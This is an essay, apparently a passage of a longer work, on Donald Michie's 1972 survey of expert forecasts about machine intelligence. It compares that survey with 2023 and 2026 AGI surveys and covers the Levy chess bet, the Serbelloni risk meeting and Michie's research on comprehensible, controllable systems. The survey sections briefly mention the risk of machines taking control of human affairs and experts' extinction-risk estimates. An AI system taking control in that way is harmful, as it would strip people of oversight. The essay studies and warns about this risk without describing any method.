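|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Show intelligence at adult human level | 2022, or about 2014 if respondents meant a range | 50, or about 42 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: tasks | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | 24 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: occupations | Be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 | 93 |
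| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 24 |

All the recent definitions are more demanding than Michie's. A machine that equalled an average adult at everything would meet his definition, but not the Forecasting Research Institute's or either of Grace and colleagues'. The later dates therefore don't show that today's experts are more pessimistic about what Michie asked about.

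Answers to the 2023 survey also depended heavily on wording. The forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation were 69 years apart, although occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The form of the question about tasks also made a large difference. People who named the year by which there was a given chance of success put the even-chance date 17 years away, while people who gave the chance of success by a given year put it 34 years away. Both differences are larger than the eight-year uncertainty about Michie's median.

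The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and 2050 is the even-chance date if it happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. On the same assumption, the experts' 75% date was 2065, which gives an overall chance of about 60%. A straight line between the two puts the overall even-chance date at about 2057, though this is approximate because it combines separate medians.

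Michie's question about human intellectual and cultural life also has a rough counterpart in the 2026 survey. There, 73% of experts thought AI would make people in the United States better at solving problems over the next 20 years, and 58% thought it would make them better at difficult decisions. But 68% expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. Michie's question allowed only one choice between "enhanced", "unaffected" and "atrophy", so it could not have recorded such a mixture.

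Answers about risk are harder to compare. Roughly half of Michie's respondents did not call the risk of takeover "negligible". Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These similar shares don't show that opinion has hardly changed, because the polls asked about risk differently.

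The two results describe different dangers, because machines could take control of human affairs without killing anyone, and people could cause a catastrophe with AI they still controlled. Michie's three words also have no agreed numerical values. A respondent who saw a 5% chance of disaster might have called it "substantial" in 1972, but would fall below the 10% line in 2023. Another might have considered a 10% chance of takeover "negligible" if they expected the machines to govern well. Neither result can be converted into the other, because Michie didn't ask his respondents for probabilities of a clearly defined outcome.

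The 2023 survey lends some plausibility to the suggestion that some respondents in 1972 expected machine intelligence to enrich human life and also saw a serious risk. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents held both views.

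## Michie's own forecasts and warnings

### The chess bet of 1968

Michie's *Nature* article does not give his own answer to the question he asked the sixty-seven people he polled, but four years before the poll he had bet money on a narrower forecast about chess. In August 1968, at a party in Edinburgh during Michie's annual workshop on machine intelligence, John McCarthy lost a game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and told him that a computer program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy, who had easily beaten a program a few weeks earlier, thought this was nonsense and offered to bet £500. Michie and McCarthy each took half of the bet.

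Levy gave these details in Levy and Newborn (1982), *The Levy Bet*, and again in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). When he made the bet, he was earning £895 a year as a programming assistant at Glasgow University. Nobody wrote the terms down, but he remembered the deadline as the end of August 1978.

Seymour Papert of MIT, who said he would have bet on five years, later added £250 to the bet, as did the chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki. In about 1974 Michie telephoned Levy to double his own share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250. The original £500 was worth $1,250, so the two totals are easy to confuse. Michie also made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had developed or helped to develop. He was evidently still confident about chess, although he had written in *Nature* only a year or so earlier that there was no objective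 basis for predicting progress in machine intelligence.

Levy defended the bet in Toronto in 1978 against CHESS 4.7, which ran on a CDC Cyber 176 mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He knew that the program could look only a few moves ahead, so he made moves whose purpose would become clear much later. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, then won the next two. In the fourth he risked a sharp opening and lost. He won the fifth, which gave him the six-game match by 3½ to 1½. Michie and McCarthy both paid, but Kozdrowicki never did. Since a program had beaten Levy in a single game, Michie and McCarthy evidently took the bet to be about a match.

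McCarthy wrote to Levy that he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to win, but the progress since 1968 had come from "brute force" programs, which examine enormous numbers of positions and use little knowledge of chess.

Levy easily won another match in 1984 against Cray Blitz, then the computer world champion. Michie later arranged for him to play Deep Thought in London, on 12 and 13 December 1989 according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*. Levy lost all four games. He had retired from serious chess in 1978, but he thought the program was stronger than he had ever been. No serious challenger had come forward in the five years between the two matches, so a program might have beaten him somewhat earlier. Michie's ten-year forecast was therefore between six and eleven years too early.

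By 1989 Michie had become more cautious. In March of that year, Keene (1989) quoted him in *Computer slayer* as arguing that the best programs might still be vulnerable to Levy's style of play, although they could examine more than 700,000 positions a second. Deep Thought beat Levy nine months later.

### The Serbelloni meeting of 1972

Michie originally planned the Serbelloni meeting as a discussion of threats from his field. In April 1971 he mentioned unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's image of their own intellect. He intended to call the meeting *The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker*, but "responsibility" in the title later became "implications", and the agenda grew to include benefits. Powell suggests that the Lighthill review, which threatened Michie's funding, influenced the change.

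The meeting ran from 11 to 15 June 1972. Five of its ten members worked at universities: Michie, McCarthy, Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse. Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow came from Xerox, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. The only member from outside the field was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a genuine member, but the director of the villa grouped her with the other men's wives, and Green's outline of the meeting leaves her out.

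Green's outline lists these risks:

- loss of freedom, as people hand decisions over to machines
- loss of control, because people cannot understand complex systems
- autonomous networks that run cities and disregard human values
- aids for "political megalomaniacs"
- "democratic tyranny" through better ways to detect, persuade and coerce people
- "cut-throat competition" between countries in machine intelligence

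The group also discussed whether people might merge with intelligent computers to form "mixed societies". Green listed this separately, as something that could be good or bad.

Michie focused on loss of control when he described the meeting in *Nature*. He expected ordinary computing to link the networks that run a city's telephones, electricity, traffic, police, banks and hospitals. These networks would probably then gain the ability to plan and make decisions, as a by-product of research on robots for space and the oceans. City dwellers could come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. He suggested procedures for auditing programs, along with two countermeasures that would also have meant more work for his own field: research on programs that can understand other programs and systems, and programs that teach people how to use intelligent systems.

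Michie did not mention megalomaniacs or international competition in the article. To guard against megalomaniacs, the group had considered having the state monitor and control access to large databases. The benefits he listed included factories that could make one-off designs again, computer aids for artists and mathematicians, and hobbyists who built their own houses or published their own writing.

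The members signed a joint conclusion that developments in computing and automation were having "increasingly important social consequences", but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. They did not call for any action.

Powell argues that it was disingenuous to say 1972 was too early. The members had already named specific risks, and she thinks they put off action partly to protect their funding and partly because they expected machine intelligence to help solve the problems it caused. Her evidence about McCarthy is mixed. She takes his remark that it was "too early to speculate" from a page by the historian Margaret Boden that also says he refused to attend, though Powell shows that he did. But Balfour had similar doubts about the timing, and so did others, according to the villa's director. The members may have sincerely believed that they could identify dangers before they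 knew the remedies. That belief is a weaker excuse for doing nothing about auditing, which could have started with the programs of 1972.

The criticism applies least to Michie, who tried to continue the work. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour had told him that the other members showed little support. He then tried to hold a second conference at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and invited the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. Each time he failed to find enough money or participants. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 but, according to Powell, could not keep his colleagues interested.

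### The integrated cognitive system

The closest Michie came to a forecast of his own in the *Nature* article concerned the primitive thinking system with seven requirements. He called it an "integrated cognitive system" and had first discussed it there two years earlier. In full, it had to be able to:

1. Form an internal representation of its surroundings that captures what matters for its task.
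2. Use the representation to make plans.
3. Check its surroundings while carrying out a plan, and choose between branches of the plan accordingly.
4. Recover when a plan fails.
5. Cope with complex and disorderly surroundings.
6. Accept new goals and work out its own ways to reach them.
7. Learn general lessons from past successes and failures, and use them to improve the representation.

Apollo's guidance software had only the third ability. Its programmers had written a routine for every probable situation, so it never had to make a plan. Michie compared it to the reflexes of an insect. But nobody could list in advance everything that might happen on a walk to the tobacconist. Michie thought people underestimate such tasks because everyone is a grandmaster at them. People have practised moving around and handling objects for most of their waking lives, so they no longer notice the skill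 involved.

He illustrated the difficulty with a simple problem devised by his colleague R. J. Popplestone. A robot without senses operates in a world with two places, "here" and "there". It can pick up an object, let go, or move to either place. There is at least one object "here", and all the objects "here" are red. The robot has to get a red object to "there". The solution is to let go of anything it is holding, go "here", pick something up and go "there".

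A program can work this out by formal logic, but it needs statements about what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. For example, it needs a statement that objects stay where they are when the robot lets go. Michie wrote that these extra statements made automatic deduction unmanageable even for this toy problem. An alternative was to simulate the world in an ordinary program, but simple simulations could not easily describe more complicated worlds.

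Michie wrote that primitive complete systems seemed "not very far off", but he gave no date for them or for the further step to near-human performance. His only timescale was for a vehicle that could explore Mars on its own, which would need all seven abilities. He wrote that a ten-year research programme would have to come first.

This forecast was much safer than Levy's chess bet, which had a clear winner. Michie did not say how primitive a complete system could be or how soon "not very far off" was, so nobody can say whether he was right.

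### The human window

Michie spent many years studying one of the risks from the Serbelloni list, loss of control over systems that people do not understand. He used chess endgames for this, and his best example came from Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories. Thompson had computed the best move for every position with a king and queen against a king and rook, working backwards one move at a time from positions where the result is known. He stored the results in a table of about four million positions.

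The side with the queen can nearly always force a win, and chess masters can normally do this against any human. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two strong players, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to do it against the table's perfect defence, according to a report by Michie that van Emden and Vellino quote in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. (Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, dates the table to the early 1980s, but Michie's report is from October 1977, so the earlier date is more reliable.) Berliner and Day wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but Thompson could not tell them because the table contained only positions and moves, not ideas such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

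A program could also play this endgame without a table, by searching through every possible line of play. People can easily understand and check such a program, but they cannot follow its calculations, because they would have to remember too many moves and countermoves. If Thompson's table were a printed book, anyone could look up a move in it, but they would not learn why the move was good. The "human window" is the range between these extremes, where people can both understand a method and carry it out. For example, a program might divide the endgame into stages, each with a clear goal, and search only a few moves ahead in each.

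Michie wanted to apply this idea to important systems that people have to supervise. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a mill where successive rollers press hot steel into thin sheets. The speeds of the rollers have to match closely, or the whole line can stop, at great expense. The company kept its operators to take over if something went wrong. But the operators could not understand how the computer ran the line, and were tempted to intervene when it was working well. After they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they were needed.

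Michie and Rory Johnston generalized the argument in their book *The Creative Computer* (1984), which Ireson-Paine (2024) quotes in *The Importance of Explainability*. They thought engineers, who had traditionally tried to get the most economical use out of machinery, should now aim to make computers' processes clear to people. Otherwise, they warned, systems would become "so complex and opaque that they will be impossible to control". Loss of control was merely frustrating in most applications of the time, but it could cause a major crisis once computers ran military warning systems, nuclear power stations and financial networks.

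The steel mill supports only part of this argument. It shows that people supervise a machine poorly when they cannot follow what it is doing. But the machine was often running more accurately than the operators realised, so it may have done no worse without them. Removing them would have been reasonable if the designers had foreseen every kind of failure. Michie's argument is strongest where designers cannot foresee every failure and a single one would be disastrous, as in a nuclear power station.

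### Programs that teach what they have learned

In 1988 Michie applied the same idea to machine learning, in which programs improve by using data. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes his three categories. A "weak" system only has to perform better as it gets more data. A "strong" system must also express what it has learned in a form people can understand. An "ultra-strong" system must teach people well enough that their own performance improves. A weak system can still perform well. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts AlphaGo, famous for defeating champions at the board game Go, in this category.

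Researchers can test whether a system is ultra-strong by dividing people into two groups at random. One group studies examples, and the other studies the machine's explanation. Both then answer new questions without looking back at the material:

benefit of the explanation = average score with the explanation − average score from examples alone

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Lun Ai found that explanations improved people's play in simple two-player games when the explanations were within the limits of what people can take in. People given explanations beyond these limits did significantly worse than those who learned on their own.

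In earlier successful tests, experts had to write explanation templates by hand for each subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this step. A program learned a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit, and language models then explained the strategy in plain English. The best test usually divides the possible faults into two roughly equal groups, because either result rules out about half of them.

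The researchers analysed results from 144 people. Forty learned on their own, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short explanations by experts. All three groups practised on circuits with feedback, then answered five questions on circuits and ten on the related problems of finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on any of the problems, so the automated explanations failed Michie's ultra-strong test.

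The experts' explanations seemed to help people who scored higher on their first question. Among these 56 people, those who read the experts' explanations did about one standard deviation better on the circuits than those who learned on their own. The language models' explanations gave no such advantage. This comparison was exploratory, so the benefit may not be real. The explanations probably differed in effect because of their length, since the experts kept to the central rule and the language models wrote much more. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, had nevertheless rated the automated explanations above the hand-written templates from earlier studies.

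The experiment is weak evidence about what AI could teach people in late 2026. The models that wrote the explanations, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best models. People also read a fixed text, so they could not ask questions as they could with a human teacher or a chatbot.

### The cost of comprehensibility

One objection is that programs people can understand may perform worse than programs designed only for results. Computer chess seems to support this. McCarthy had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, but most of the progress came from brute force. Van Emden and Vellino knew of no program that could play strong chess and explain its moves as a human player would.

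Michie's best counterexample was about soybean diseases. As Michie (1985) recounts in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, researchers in Illinois gave a program 307 cases, each with 35 observations about a plant and a confirmed diagnosis of one of 19 diseases. The program worked out rules that linked the observations to the diseases. The researchers also wrote rules based on interviews with Barry Jacobsen, a soybean disease specialist, and tested both sets on 376 new cases. The program's rules were right more than 99% of the time, compared with 83% for Jacobsen's. He worked hard to improve his rules but reached only 93%, so he adopted the program's rules for his own reference.

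In this case the readable rules were also more accurate, but the task was to sort plants into a few categories, using observations people already knew how to make. Strong chess may not reduce to rules that people can remember. Michie seems to have accepted this possibility, because he thought researchers should find out for each task whether a human window existed.

Van Emden and Vellino argue that comprehensible programs can be cheaper. A complete table needs the most memory and a complete search needs the most computing, while a program that uses concepts needs a moderate amount of each. The cheapest computer able to do the job would therefore probably run a program that uses concepts. They admit that they have to assume an idealised market for their endgame, because even the cheapest real computer can now store the whole table. Their argument is also about the cost of reaching a given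 level of performance, and does not show that a comprehensible program can match the best performance in every task.

Baskar and colleagues reply more generally that Michie's criteria apply to what a machine communicates, so it can use any internal model if it can explain its decisions in a form people understand. This could avoid much of the loss in performance, but a clear explanation may still misdescribe how the machine reached its decision. An operator who trusted such an explanation might be no better off than those at the steel mill.

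One of their examples avoids this problem by using the explanation to make the decision. In a system that diagnoses Covid-19 from chest X-rays, neural networks estimate the probability of features such as cloudy areas in the lungs. A decision tree, a series of simple tests that people can read, then makes the diagnosis, and the explanation lists the tests that led to it. The system predicted about as well as a neural network that did the whole job. In one case, it ruled out Covid-19 partly because it found little sign of cloudiness. A senior radiologist who read the explanation pointed out that the system had missed a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with the disease.
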